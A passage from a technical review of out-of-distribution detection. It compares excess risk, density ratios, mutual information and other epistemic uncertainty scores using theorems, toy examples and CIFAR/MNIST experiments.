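where σ²(x) is the variance of the label. If that variance is the same everywhere and the OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region, the expected squared error ranks inputs exactly as the density ratio does. If the label variance differs between inputs, it distorts the ranking. It is 0.25 for a 50–50 label and about 0.01 for a label that is 99% certain, so the input with the nearly certain label has to be about 25 times rarer to get the same score.

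Even in the favourable case, the actual excess risk is a worse detector than its expected value, because a model's prediction can be right by luck. Suppose the training density at every OOD input is a tenth of the density at every in-distribution input. The expected excess risk is then ten times higher on OOD inputs, so it separates the two groups perfectly. But if the errors are normally distributed around zero, a random OOD input has a larger squared error than a random in-distribution input only about 80% of the time, so the actual excess risk has an AUROC of about 0.8.

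### An example where excess risk carries no information

Excess risk fails completely in the following example. The training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD inputs follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. The label is a number with mean 3 and the same noise at every input. The model ignores the input and always predicts the average training label, say 3.1.

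Under squared loss the excess risk is (3.1 − 3)² = 0.01 at every input, familiar or not. Every comparison is a tie, and AUROC counts a tie as one half, so the excess risk has an AUROC of 0.5. The density ratio is

exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(2x − 2),

which rises with x, so the ideal detector simply ranks inputs by x. The difference between a random OOD input and a random familiar one is normal with mean 2 and variance 2. It is positive with probability 0.92, which is the AUROC of the density ratio. Better training would not close the gap. With more data the average label approaches 3, and the excess risk approaches zero at every input alike.

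This example is extreme because the label has nothing to do with the input. Paplhám and colleagues built a milder one, a regression problem on an interval, in which they knew every quantity exactly. The true curve oscillates rapidly near the left end, the noise is large on the right, and training data are scarce around 0.4. They trained a model on 50 points, took inputs spread evenly over the interval as the OOD data, and marked the 20% of inputs that each ideal score ranked highest. Excess risk picked out inputs where the model was wrong, and the density ratio picked out those where data were scarce. The inputs marked by both scores made up at most 35% of those marked by either. Two sets chosen at random would give about 11%, so the scores were related but far from interchangeable.

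### Why the input density is not enough either

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that scores computed from label predictions cannot express uncertainty about whether an input belongs to the domain. They call this domain uncertainty and want to model it with a density over inputs. One of their arguments is that disagreement among M ensemble members can contribute at most ln M nats of entropy, or about 1.6 nats for five members. Inputs that have shifted by very different amounts can therefore get similar scores. This is a bigger problem for measuring the size of a shift than for detecting one. If every OOD input reached the maximum and every familiar input stayed below it, the AUROC would be 1.

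Low input density is not the ideal score either, since the ideal score also depends on p_out. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the same two normal distributions. A detector that flags low density under the exact p_in ranks inputs by their distance from 0. It raises false alarms at −2, where OOD inputs are extremely rare, and its AUROC is about 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the ideal score. A badly wrong density model, centred far to the left of all the data, would rank inputs by x and reach 0.92.

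The density also depends on how finely a model describes its inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If a density model tracks individual breeds, a typical dog can look 100 times less likely than a typical cat, although neither is OOD. A model that ignored breeds would be better for detecting other animals.

The density ratio is the ideal score, but nobody can compute it without knowing which OOD inputs will turn up. This is a fair defence of practical scores that fall short of it. It does not support the claim that excess risk is the ideal, because even the exact excess risk may contain no information about where an input came from.

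### Inputs that may not need flagging

Someone who only wants to avoid bad predictions has no reason to reject the OOD inputs in the example with two normal distributions, because the model's predictions are as good on them as on familiar inputs. On this view, the low excess risk is correct, and the AUROC of 0.5 reflects a flaw in the benchmark, which rewards flagging OOD inputs even when the model handles them well.

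Li and colleagues criticize epistemic scores but accept much of this for covariate shift. A model that reads scans from several hospitals, or both typed and handwritten digits, should usually handle the change instead of flagging the input as unfamiliar. Designers also build networks to ignore some changes. For example, moving an object within an image should barely affect a convolutional network's prediction, so the prediction is a poor indicator that the object has moved.

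Forcing a model to be uncertain on unfamiliar inputs can make it less useful. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to assign equal probability to every class on a set of outlier images. It improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most of the new classes they tried, but accuracy on shifted images of the familiar classes fell by over 10%.

The reply is convincing if the aim is to avoid errors, but OOD detection benchmarks test a different task. In them, a typed digit from outside the training distribution counts as a miss if the detector accepts it, even if the classifier reads it correctly. Paplhám and colleagues note that the ideal score changes once the task includes the classifier's accuracy as well as detection. Even then, excess risk need not be the best score. To minimize the expected loss on the inputs it accepts, a model should reject those with the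 highest total risk, since noisy labels cause losses too.

### Inputs without a correct label

The reply also assumes that every unfamiliar input has true label probabilities to compare the prediction with. Kotelevskii and Panov list this assumption as a limitation of their own framework, and their example of a pigeon shown to a cat-or-dog classifier violates it. The training distribution does not define these probabilities where training images never occur. The probability of a label given an input is the joint density of input and label divided by the density of the input, and both densities are zero there.

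Without the true probabilities, the excess risk can be almost anything. Suppose the classifier gives the pigeon a probability of 0.95 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog":

| Probabilities assumed to be true (cat, dog) | Excess risk under log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0, 1 | 3.00 |

A 50–50 split is a convention, and no number of pigeon photographs could confirm it. The excess risk has no true value here, so there can be no perfect estimate of it.

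With a third label, "neither", the pigeon would have a clear correct answer. The classifier gives that label a probability of zero, so its log loss on the pigeon would be infinite and its excess risk would detect the pigeon perfectly. But calculating that excess risk requires already knowing that the picture shows neither a cat nor a dog, which is what the detection method is meant to determine.

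Kotelevskii and Panov distinguish "soft-OOD" inputs, such as blurred photographs of familiar classes, from "hard-OOD" inputs, for which the predicted probabilities are meaningless. Many standard benchmarks use images of new classes, which are hard-OOD.

### Unlimited training data

Where the true probabilities exist, a Bayesian forecaster can at least calculate its expected excess risk, which under log loss is the mutual information. Li and colleagues argue that this measure of epistemic uncertainty cannot be the right score for detecting OOD inputs. With unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior collapses onto a single setting of the parameters and epistemic uncertainty disappears. OOD inputs would still exist, but the score could no longer detect them.

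Small uncertainty values are not enough to support the argument. If a score shrinks towards zero everywhere but the order of the inputs stays the same, its AUROC does not change. In the formula for the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, multiplying N by 1,000 divides the variance by 1,000 at every input where training data can occur, so the rare inputs still have the highest scores. The signal is lost only if the uncertainty reaches exactly zero, becomes too small to estimate, or shrinks faster on OOD inputs than on familiar ones.

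To illustrate the effect, Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to features from an ImageNet network, with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the classes. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary network. But they plotted the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, which reflects total uncertainty, so the experiment shows that the benefit of averaging over a posterior can fade with more data, but not how mutual information would have ranked the same images.

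### When training data leave the question open

The collapse is not guaranteed. Young's construction has two types of input: type A labels are fair coin flips, and a hidden bit determines the type B labels. However much type A data the model sees, the mutual information is zero for type A inputs and ln 2 for type B inputs, so it detects type B inputs with an AUROC of 1. The actual excess risk of the Bayesian forecast does too. The forecast gives each label a probability of 1/2, which is exactly right for type A but has an excess risk of ln 2 for type B, whatever the value of the hidden bit.

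The two arguments differ in whether the training data determine the model's predictions outside the region where training inputs occur. Li and colleagues assume that once the data determine the parameters, the predictions are determined everywhere. In Young's construction, two hypotheses agree on type A inputs and disagree on type B, so type A data can never distinguish them.

More in-distribution data can even raise uncertainty elsewhere. Young demonstrated this with two Gaussian-process models of a curve that are identical between −3 and 3 and differ outside that interval. As the training set grew from 2 to 32 points inside the interval, the mutual information at 4 rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The added points give no evidence about which model is right, but they sharpen each model's prediction at 4, which makes the two predictions easier to tell apart. The increase is small, but the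 unlimited-data argument assumes a decrease.

Young uses the construction to divide predictive uncertainty into three parts:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for a forecaster who knows the hidden bit;
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the training distribution would remove;
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data collected in a different way would remove.

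Unlimited training data removes sample-reducible uncertainty but not mechanism-reducible uncertainty. Li and colleagues' argument therefore holds against a detector that relies on sample-reducible uncertainty, but fails where mechanism-reducible uncertainty remains.

One might object that researchers who call epistemic uncertainty reducible only mean that some data, from any source, would reduce it. Young replies that reducibility then depends on how the data are collected, as it does in the division. Young also argues that researchers often rely on the narrower meaning in practice, for example when they validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it falls as the training set grows.

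The construction allows no type B inputs in the training data, but real training sets may contain a few examples of nearly everything. Young also considers the case where type B inputs make up a small share of the training data and their labels match the bit only 90% of the time. The mutual information at type B starts at 0.368 nats. If one training input in a million is of type B, Young's bound shows that at least a quarter of that uncertainty remains until the training set exceeds about 780,000 examples. Uncertainty about a region can therefore persist even if the training data don't exclude it completely. Ten labels collected directly from type B would reduce the mutual information there to at most 0.006 nats.

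Mechanism-reducible uncertainty is still not equivalent to unfamiliarity. A type C could also be missing from the training data but have the same label under every remaining hypothesis. The mutual information at type C would then be zero, so the score would not flag it. Excess risk also depends on the model's predictions. If a network trained on type A happened to predict type B labels correctly and with full confidence, its excess risk on type B would be zero too. Young separately proves that the estimate can fail, because trained ensembles can lose disagreement that an exact posterior would retain.

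### How the prior decides

The hypotheses that remain plausible after training a neural network depend on its architecture and its prior, the distribution over the weights before training. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) studied whether exact Bayesian inference makes a network uncertain away from its data in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. They start with a model class containing only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data reveal which function is correct, epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere, including outside the training region. In Young's construction, by contrast, the hypotheses differ only where there are no data.

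Their favourable case is a Gaussian process with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. A kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related before any data arrive, and under the RBF kernel that relation fades with distance. The posterior variance at x, which is the expected excess risk under squared loss, is

prior variance at x − Σ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ), summed over the training inputs xᵢ.

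Here k is the kernel and the weights βᵢ depend on the data. The prior variance is the same everywhere, and the sum resembles a standard estimate of the input density. The uncertainty is therefore roughly a constant minus p_in(x), which is close to the score a density-based detector would use.

Exact Bayesian inference from the same noise-free training point can give very different posterior variances, depending on the prior. For a Gaussian process prior with an RBF kernel, a variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, the posterior variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 from the point, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and 0.98 at a distance of 2. If the prior instead allows only straight lines through the origin, one point away from the origin fixes the slope, so the posterior variance is zero everywhere.

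Common neural networks lack the properties that make the RBF case work. A Bayesian neural network becomes a Gaussian process, which allows exact inference, as its layers become infinitely wide. D'Angelo and Henning examined the resulting kernel for ReLU units, a standard building block of deep networks. Its prior variance changes from input to input, and they found no clear relation between the kernel and the distance between inputs. On a two-dimensional problem, the uncertainty followed the data less well than with the RBF kernel. They saw similar behavior in networks of moderate width, whose posterior they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. Cosine units, by contrast, produced uncertainty much like that of the RBF kernel.

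They also trained the infinitely wide ReLU model on 1,000 images from pairs of MNIST digits. The most uncertain familiar test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain image of clothing from another dataset. This shows that the ranges overlap, but it is only weak evidence about the AUROC. Their clearest results come from problems with one or two input dimensions. They expect the link to density to weaken badly for high-dimensional data such as images, even with the RBF kernel.

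D'Angelo and Henning show that choosing a prior to keep uncertainty high away from the data can make predictions worse. They fitted a periodic curve twice, once with an RBF prior and once with a prior that favours periodic functions. The periodic prior had about half the average error on held-out points, 0.014 against 0.029, although the results varied considerably between runs. It also made the observed data more probable. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the training region, because a few periods were enough to predict the rest of the curve. The RBF prior was better for OOD detection because it did not use the curve's periodicity.

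## Theorems and scaling experiments on the estimates: do they track excess risk?

In practice, researchers compute an epistemic score from a few trained networks, or from a single network with an extra output. This score can be wrong even where the true excess risk would be informative. A criticism applies to excess risk itself if the problem would remain with a perfect estimate; otherwise, it applies only to the estimate.

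### Where mutual information works

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives conditions under which mutual information is a good estimate. Suppose the model family contains the truth, and the training set is so large that the posterior has narrowed to a small, bell-shaped region around the right parameters. With n training examples, the mutual information at an input is then approximately

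(1/2n) Σ σ²(y) / p(y), summed over the labels y,

where σ²(y)/n is the variance of the predicted probability of y across repeated training sets.

For a coin with probability p of heads, σ² is p(1 − p) for both sides, so the formula gives 1/(2n) for any p. After 100 tosses that is 0.005 nats. The average excess risk over many sets of 100 tosses is also about 0.005, because the KL divergence reduces to the same expression when errors are small. The excess risk in a single set can be quite different, such as zero if the observed frequency equals p, or about 0.02 if it is two standard errors off.

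Mutual information tracks the average error of a well-specified model with plenty of data. But a large neural network can usually fit its training set equally well with very different weights, so its posterior may not narrow as the data grows.

### Wimmer's axioms

Wimmer and colleagues asked whether mutual information behaves as a measure of ignorance should, even when the model's belief about the label probabilities is known exactly. They proposed six properties:

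- A0: total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- A1: epistemic uncertainty is zero if the belief puts all its weight on one set of label probabilities.
- A2: total and epistemic uncertainty are highest when the belief is uniform.
- A3: spreading the belief out without moving its mean does not lower total or epistemic uncertainty. In the strict version, it raises both.
- A4: moving the belief towards equal label probabilities, without changing its shape, does not lower total or aleatoric uncertainty.
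- A5: moving the belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Mutual information breaks A2 because it is lower for a coin with a completely unknown bias than for a coin with two identical faces. It also breaks A5, as the table shows with two ensembles whose members differ by the same amount.

| Predictions of the two members | Mutual information (nats) | Expected excess risk under the Brier score |
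|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

Log loss penalizes an error of a given size more heavily when the true probability is close to 0 or 1, so the second ensemble has a higher expected excess risk. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally. Mutual information violates A5 because of the log loss, so a more accurate estimate of it would still violate the axiom.

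Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information breaks A3, but this appears to be a mistake. Spreading the belief around a fixed mean leaves the entropy of the averaged prediction unchanged but lowers the average entropy of the individual predictions, because entropy is concave. Mutual information therefore goes up. Their example compares beliefs with means of 0.7 and 0.5, which A3 does not cover.

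No measure can satisfy both A2 and the strict version of A3. If a coin's probability of heads, b, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the belief about b is uniform. Replacing each possible b with 1 (a two-headed coin) with probability b, and with 0 (a two-tailed coin) otherwise, keeps the mean the same but spreads the belief out more. Strict A3 therefore requires the new belief to have higher epistemic uncertainty than the uniform one, but A2 requires the uniform belief to have the highest.

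Expected excess risk satisfies strict A3 under every strictly proper scoring rule, so it breaks A2. This is a criticism of excess risk itself, and anyone who thinks complete ignorance should get the highest score needs a different measure. The violation could matter for OOD detection if some unfamiliar inputs leave the model with a vague belief, because those inputs would rank below ones where confident predictions conflict.

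Their experiments, by contrast, concern the estimates. They trained ensembles of ten networks on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, although the randomness in the labels had not changed. They also trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on random polygons. With a deep ensemble, both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose. With a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network, almost the whole increase was in the epistemic estimate. Both methods were tested on the same polygons, so the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the method.

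### A ceiling set by the number of members

The mutual information of an ensemble with M members cannot exceed ln M. The average prediction q̄ includes each member's prediction qᵢ with weight 1/M, so q̄(y) is at least qᵢ(y)/M for every label y, and the ratio qᵢ(y)/q̄(y) is at most M. The KL divergence from qᵢ to q̄ averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most ln M. Mutual information is the average of these divergences over the members, so it has the same upper bound. For five members, the bound is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats.

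Aldomà and colleagues derive a closely related limit on the entropy of the averaged prediction. They use the fact that the logarithm of a sum of M positive terms exceeds the logarithm of the largest term by at most ln M.

The mutual information of a five-member ensemble reaches its ceiling of ln 5 (1.61 nats) only if no two members give any probability to the same label. With two labels, mutual information cannot exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats), so the ensemble's ceiling makes no difference. With ten labels, that limit rises to ln 10 (2.30 nats), and the size of the ensemble restricts the score. Excess risk under log loss has no upper limit. If every member gives a probability of 0.0001 to a label that is certain to occur, the excess risk is 9.2 nats, while the mutual information can be zero.

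Aldomà and colleagues trained five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers from SVHN. The house numbers did not have systematically higher mutual information than the CIFAR-10 images. The ceiling on mutual information is unlikely to be the main reason. A CIFAR-10 image would come close to the ceiling only if the five networks' predictions hardly overlapped, but each network classified about 68% of these images correctly, so they must often have agreed.

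### Networks that report their own epistemic uncertainty

Evidential deep learning uses less compute than an ensemble by training one network to output a distribution over the label probabilities. With two labels, this is usually a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it becomes narrower as a + b grows. The width is supposed to express epistemic uncertainty, but the training data contain only labels, so the loss has to train the network to output the right width.

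In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved that minimizing a loss in this way does not favor outputs that represent the network's epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The two standard ways of defining the loss fail differently. Suppose a label has a true probability of 0.9 and the network can output either Beta(9, 1) or Beta(900, 100). Both have mean 0.9, but the second is much narrower.

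| Reported distribution | Average of the log losses | Log loss of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.383 | 0.325 |
| Beta(900, 100) | 0.326 | 0.325 |
| All weight on 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The first kind of loss averages the log loss over the reported distribution. Narrowing that distribution around the right value always lowers the loss, however many examples the network was trained on. The second kind is the log loss of the average prediction, which depends only on the distribution's mean, so its width doesn't affect the loss.

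Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended the analysis to regression and counts. They also considered the usual remedy, a penalty on narrow distributions, whose strength λ in effect sets the total uncertainty the network distributes over its training examples. They proved that for any data-generating process there is some λ and some input for which the reported distribution is wrong. This result is weak on its own, because another λ might still work.

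Their experiment is more informative. They used a known process with two labels, retrained an ordinary classifier on 100 fresh datasets, and took the spread of its predictions as the reference. For all six values of λ they tried, between 0 and 0.5, the evidential networks' distributions were fairly far from the reference, both in regions with training data and in regions without. They also trained networks without the penalty 40 times on the same 1,000 examples. With the first kind of loss, the output distributions were still narrowing after 15,000 passes through the data, and with the second kind, the output parameters differed widely between runs.

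These results concern estimates of excess risk and don't show how well the true excess risk would perform. Jürgens and colleagues point out that OOD detection needs only scores that rank inputs correctly, which may explain why evidential networks do well on it. They suggest that these scores may act as density estimates in the network's feature space. If so, good detection results would not show that the networks measure excess risk.

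### Far from the training data

An uncertainty score should arguably keep rising as an input moves further from anything the network has seen. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, proved that for classifiers built from ReLU units it generally levels off. Their theorem covers the highest class probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the averaged prediction and mutual information. The argument follows a single input feature as it grows without limit:

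1. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network's raw class scores, called logits, are straight-line functions of the input.
2. The units have finitely many patterns of on and off, and each pattern holds in one convex region. A growing feature therefore eventually carries the input into a region that it never leaves.
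3. In that region each logit rises or falls at a constant rate. If the rates differ, the gaps between the logits keep growing, and the softmax function gives one class a probability approaching 1.
4. Once every member's prediction has settled, so has any score computed from those predictions.

The theorem requires every logit to keep changing as the feature grows. This condition can fail if a boundary between two predicted classes runs parallel to the feature's axis.

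The score can settle at a high or low level. If all five members of an ensemble settle on the same class, mutual information approaches zero. If three settle on one class and two on another, it approaches 0.673 nats, close to the maximum for two labels. Ulmer and Cinà found large regions of constant uncertainty on a two-dimensional toy problem, but these were less apparent with an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members. The theorem shows that the score stops changing with distance, so detection then depends on how much the members happen to disagree.

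Excess risk can keep growing far from the data after the mutual information has levelled off. Suppose the true labels there are 50–50 and every ensemble member favours the same class, with a gap of 3x between the two logits at feature value x. For large x, the excess risk under log loss is about 1.5x − 0.69 nats, or 14.3 nats at x = 10, while the mutual information is practically zero. The mutual information is therefore a poor estimate of excess risk in this case. This problem is more relevant to the medical records that Ulmer and Cinà had in mind than to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

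### What disagreement between trained networks measures

In the usual Bayesian interpretation, the members of a deep ensemble are samples from the posterior. Young proved two theorems about cases in which their disagreement depends instead on how the networks were trained.

In the first case, networks train on many related datasets and learn to turn each dataset into a forecast. If there is a single best forecaster and training finds it, all the networks make the same predictions, so their disagreement falls to zero even if the exact mutual information is positive.

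Young tested this with a version of the hidden-bit construction in which the labels match the bit 90% of the time. The training data contain no information about the bit, so half the members of an ensemble sampled from the true posterior would predict 0.9 and half would predict 0.1, giving a mutual information of 0.368 nats. But each network minimizes its expected loss by predicting 0.5. In ensembles of eight small networks, the estimated mutual information was 0.231 nats early in training and 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training. The actual excess risk of a 0.5 forecast is 0.368 nats whichever value the bit has, so the estimate became less accurate with longer training.

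The second theorem is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members all train on one fixed dataset. It covers linear models with more weights than training examples and no noise in the labels. Training changes the weights only in the directions that the data constrain and leaves the random starting values in all other directions. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input x is

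α² × (squared length of the part of x that the training inputs do not constrain).

If the true weights come from a normal prior with standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance is the same expression with τ² in place of α². The ensemble's variance is therefore off by a factor of (α/τ)², where the experimenter sets α by choosing how to initialize the networks. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, the formula had a median error of 1.9%.

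For example, suppose a model has two weights and a single training input, (1, 0). Training determines the first weight and does not change the second. At the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2), the ensemble variances are α² and 4α², and the exact posterior variances are τ² and 4τ². The estimate may be far too large or too small, but it ranks the two inputs correctly because it is off by the same factor, α²/τ², at every input. Young's second theorem is therefore a serious problem for using the variance's numerical value, but not for ranking inputs in this setting. The ranking could change if the prior allowed more variation in some weights than in others and the initialization did not match it.

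### Estimates that collapse as networks grow

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that estimates of epistemic uncertainty often fall as networks get larger, although a larger network might be expected to have more of it because it can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the width of the layers and the number of training images. They repeated the experiment using Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes per image.

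On MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with few training images, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected it to peak. They call this region the epistemic uncertainty hole.

For a given training set, the larger networks had lower mutual information, but they were also more accurate. The Bayes risk does not depend on the network, so their average excess risk under zero-one loss was lower too. Mutual information may therefore still track excess risk even though it falls with network size.

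The results for small training sets are harder to excuse. Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks, a standard image classifier, on subsets of CIFAR-10. Adding data lowered mutual information only when the training set had more than about a thousand images. Below that size, adding data raised it, although more data should reduce the excess risk. With the smallest training sets, mutual information was also about the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images.

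To measure the effect on OOD detection, they used clothing images as the unfamiliar data for the MNIST networks and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks. Clothing had higher average mutual information than digits at every network size, but the difference shrank as the networks in the ensemble got larger. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on few images and for small networks trained on many, meaning that familiar images tended to score higher than unfamiliar ones. Detection worked well for large networks with large training sets, which is the more common combination in practice.

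Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed that a large network may already behave like an average of many smaller ones. If so, the members of an ensemble of large networks agree because the averaging inside each has removed most of their differences.

Suppose there are two labels, and half of all small models predict 0.9 for the first label while the other half predict 0.1. If each ensemble member is one small model, the mutual information is 0.368 nats. If each member is instead the average of 100 randomly chosen small models, most members predict between 0.42 and 0.58, and the mutual information falls by over 99%, to about 0.003 nats. The overall average is 0.5 in both cases, so if the true probability is 0.9, the excess risk that mutual information is used to estimate stays at 0.368 nats.

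Kirsch demonstrated the collapse in explicit ensembles of ensembles and found similar behaviour in wider models, including ResNets and vision transformers. Splitting large models into diverse sub-models recovered epistemic uncertainty, which supports the explanation and suggests that the information was still in the network. Shrinking every score by the same factor would not explain the AUROCs below 0.5 in Fellaji and Pennerath's experiments.

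### Retraining on many datasets

When researchers know the process that generates the data, they can train a network again and again on fresh datasets and see how its errors vary. Under squared loss, the average excess risk at an input over these repetitions is

(average prediction − true mean)² + variance of the predictions.

The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over all the networks. The variance comes from the choice of training data and from randomness in training, such as the starting weights. The members of a deep ensemble share one training set, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness in training.

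Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, measured these parts on a one-dimensional regression problem. The true curve is hard to learn on the left, where there is almost no noise, and simple on the right, where there is a lot. They drew 20 datasets, trained ten networks on each, and used the variance across all 200 networks as the reference. The table compares this variance with the epistemic estimates of several common methods, averaged over the test inputs.

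| Method | Variance, 100 training examples | Variance, 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining (reference) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance. Giving each member a random resample of the data did not help. Jiménez and colleagues write that all the methods fell below the reference, but the estimates in the last three rows exceed it with 100 examples, and those in the last two still do with 500. They attribute high estimates from Bayesian methods on small datasets to a failure to learn the process. The variance estimates therefore differ widely between methods,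 and deep ensembles underestimate the variance here.

None of these estimates includes the bias. With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's average bias was 0.147, so its average squared bias was at least 0.147², or 0.022. The bias alone therefore added at least three times the excess risk estimated from the ensemble's variance. On the left of the curve, where the ensemble missed the true shape, its epistemic estimate was low because its members made the same mistake. Excess risk includes this mistake in full, so the failure is again in the estimate.

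They saw the same problems on a large real dataset. They could not draw fresh samples there, so they divided the training data into 100 separate parts of 12,067 examples and trained five networks on each.

A score labelled aleatoric can contain much of the excess risk that the epistemic score misses. A regression network that predicts the noise level learns it from the squared distances between its predictions and the labels. Jiménez and colleagues give the expected value of this learned variance as the true noise variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean. This sum is the total risk under squared loss, but most papers report it as aleatoric uncertainty. As expected from this formula, the ensemble reported high aleatoric uncertainty on the left of the curve, even though the labels there had almost no noise.

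## Experiments that compare aleatoric and epistemic scores for OOD detection

An epistemic score that estimates excess risk badly could still detect OOD images better than other scores from the same networks. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by comparing mutual information with the entropy of the averaged prediction. Later researchers also tested the aleatoric component alone, which should be a poor detector by Smith and Gal's reasoning.

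### Blurred images and unknown classes

Kotelevskii and Panov expected Bayes risk to fail at OOD detection. They trained ensembles of 20 networks on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, using two standard architectures and three strictly proper losses (the log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score). Their OOD images were house numbers from SVHN, the CIFAR dataset that the ensemble had not seen, and mildly blurred copies of both CIFAR datasets.

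In their terms, a blurred image of a class in the training data is soft-OOD, a case of covariate shift, and any image of a class outside the training data is hard-OOD, a case of semantic shift. A blurred CIFAR-100 photograph is therefore soft-OOD for an ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 but hard-OOD for one trained on CIFAR-10.

The table gives the AUROC of each risk, averaged over several ways of estimating it from the ensemble.

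| Trained on | OOD images | Type | Bayes risk | Excess risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | Soft | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-100 | Hard | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Hard | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Hard | 0.945 | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-100 | Soft | 0.714 | 0.776 | 0.742 |
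| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | Hard | 0.880 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Hard | 0.794 | 0.727 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Hard | 0.849 | 0.740 | 0.846 |

Excess risk beat Bayes risk in both soft cases, as Kotelevskii and Panov had expected, but Bayes risk beat excess risk in five of the six hard cases. Its lead was only about 0.01 for the CIFAR-10 networks, which means little on its own, but the result was much clearer for the CIFAR-100 networks. With house numbers as the OOD data, Bayes risk ranked a random house number above a random familiar image about 85% of the time, compared with 74% for excess risk.

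The one hard case in which excess risk beat Bayes risk also involved blurring, and blurring helped excess risk relative to Bayes risk even when the classes were unknown. With the CIFAR-10 networks, excess risk was 0.010 below Bayes risk on sharp CIFAR-100 images and 0.012 above it on blurred ones. With the CIFAR-100 networks, blurring the CIFAR-10 images cut excess risk's deficit from 0.067 to 0.026. Blurred images of unknown classes are unfamiliar in two ways, and here the unknown classes favoured Bayes risk while the blur favoured excess risk.

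The Bayes-risk column averages two estimates. The first is the average of the members' own risks, which under log loss is their average entropy. The second is the risk of the averaged prediction, which under log loss is the entropy that most papers call total uncertainty. The column's good results do not come only from the second estimate, because the first alone beat Bregman information, which generalizes mutual information to any proper loss, in the same five hard cases. With CIFAR-100 networks and house numbers, the first estimate had an AUROC of 0.850 and Bregman information had 0.751.

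Excess risk was also more sensitive than Bayes risk to a mismatch between the training loss and the scoring loss. Kotelevskii and Panov repeated the tests using one loss to train the networks and another to compute the scores, for example training with the log loss and estimating excess risk under the Brier score. With CIFAR-100 networks and house numbers, the AUROC of excess risk fell from 0.740 to 0.655, while that of Bayes risk stayed at 0.849. On blurred CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC of excess risk fell from 0.776 to 0.728, still above the 0.710 for Bayes risk. Mutual information is usually computed from networks trained with the log loss, which avoids this mismatch.

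All these values come from the 2024 preprint. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the work, concludes that the measures are useful for detecting OOD and misclassified images. The preprint's results support that claim for all three risks, since every AUROC in the table is far above 0.5, but they don't support the stronger claim that the epistemic score is the best of the three.

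### Sixteen pairs of datasets

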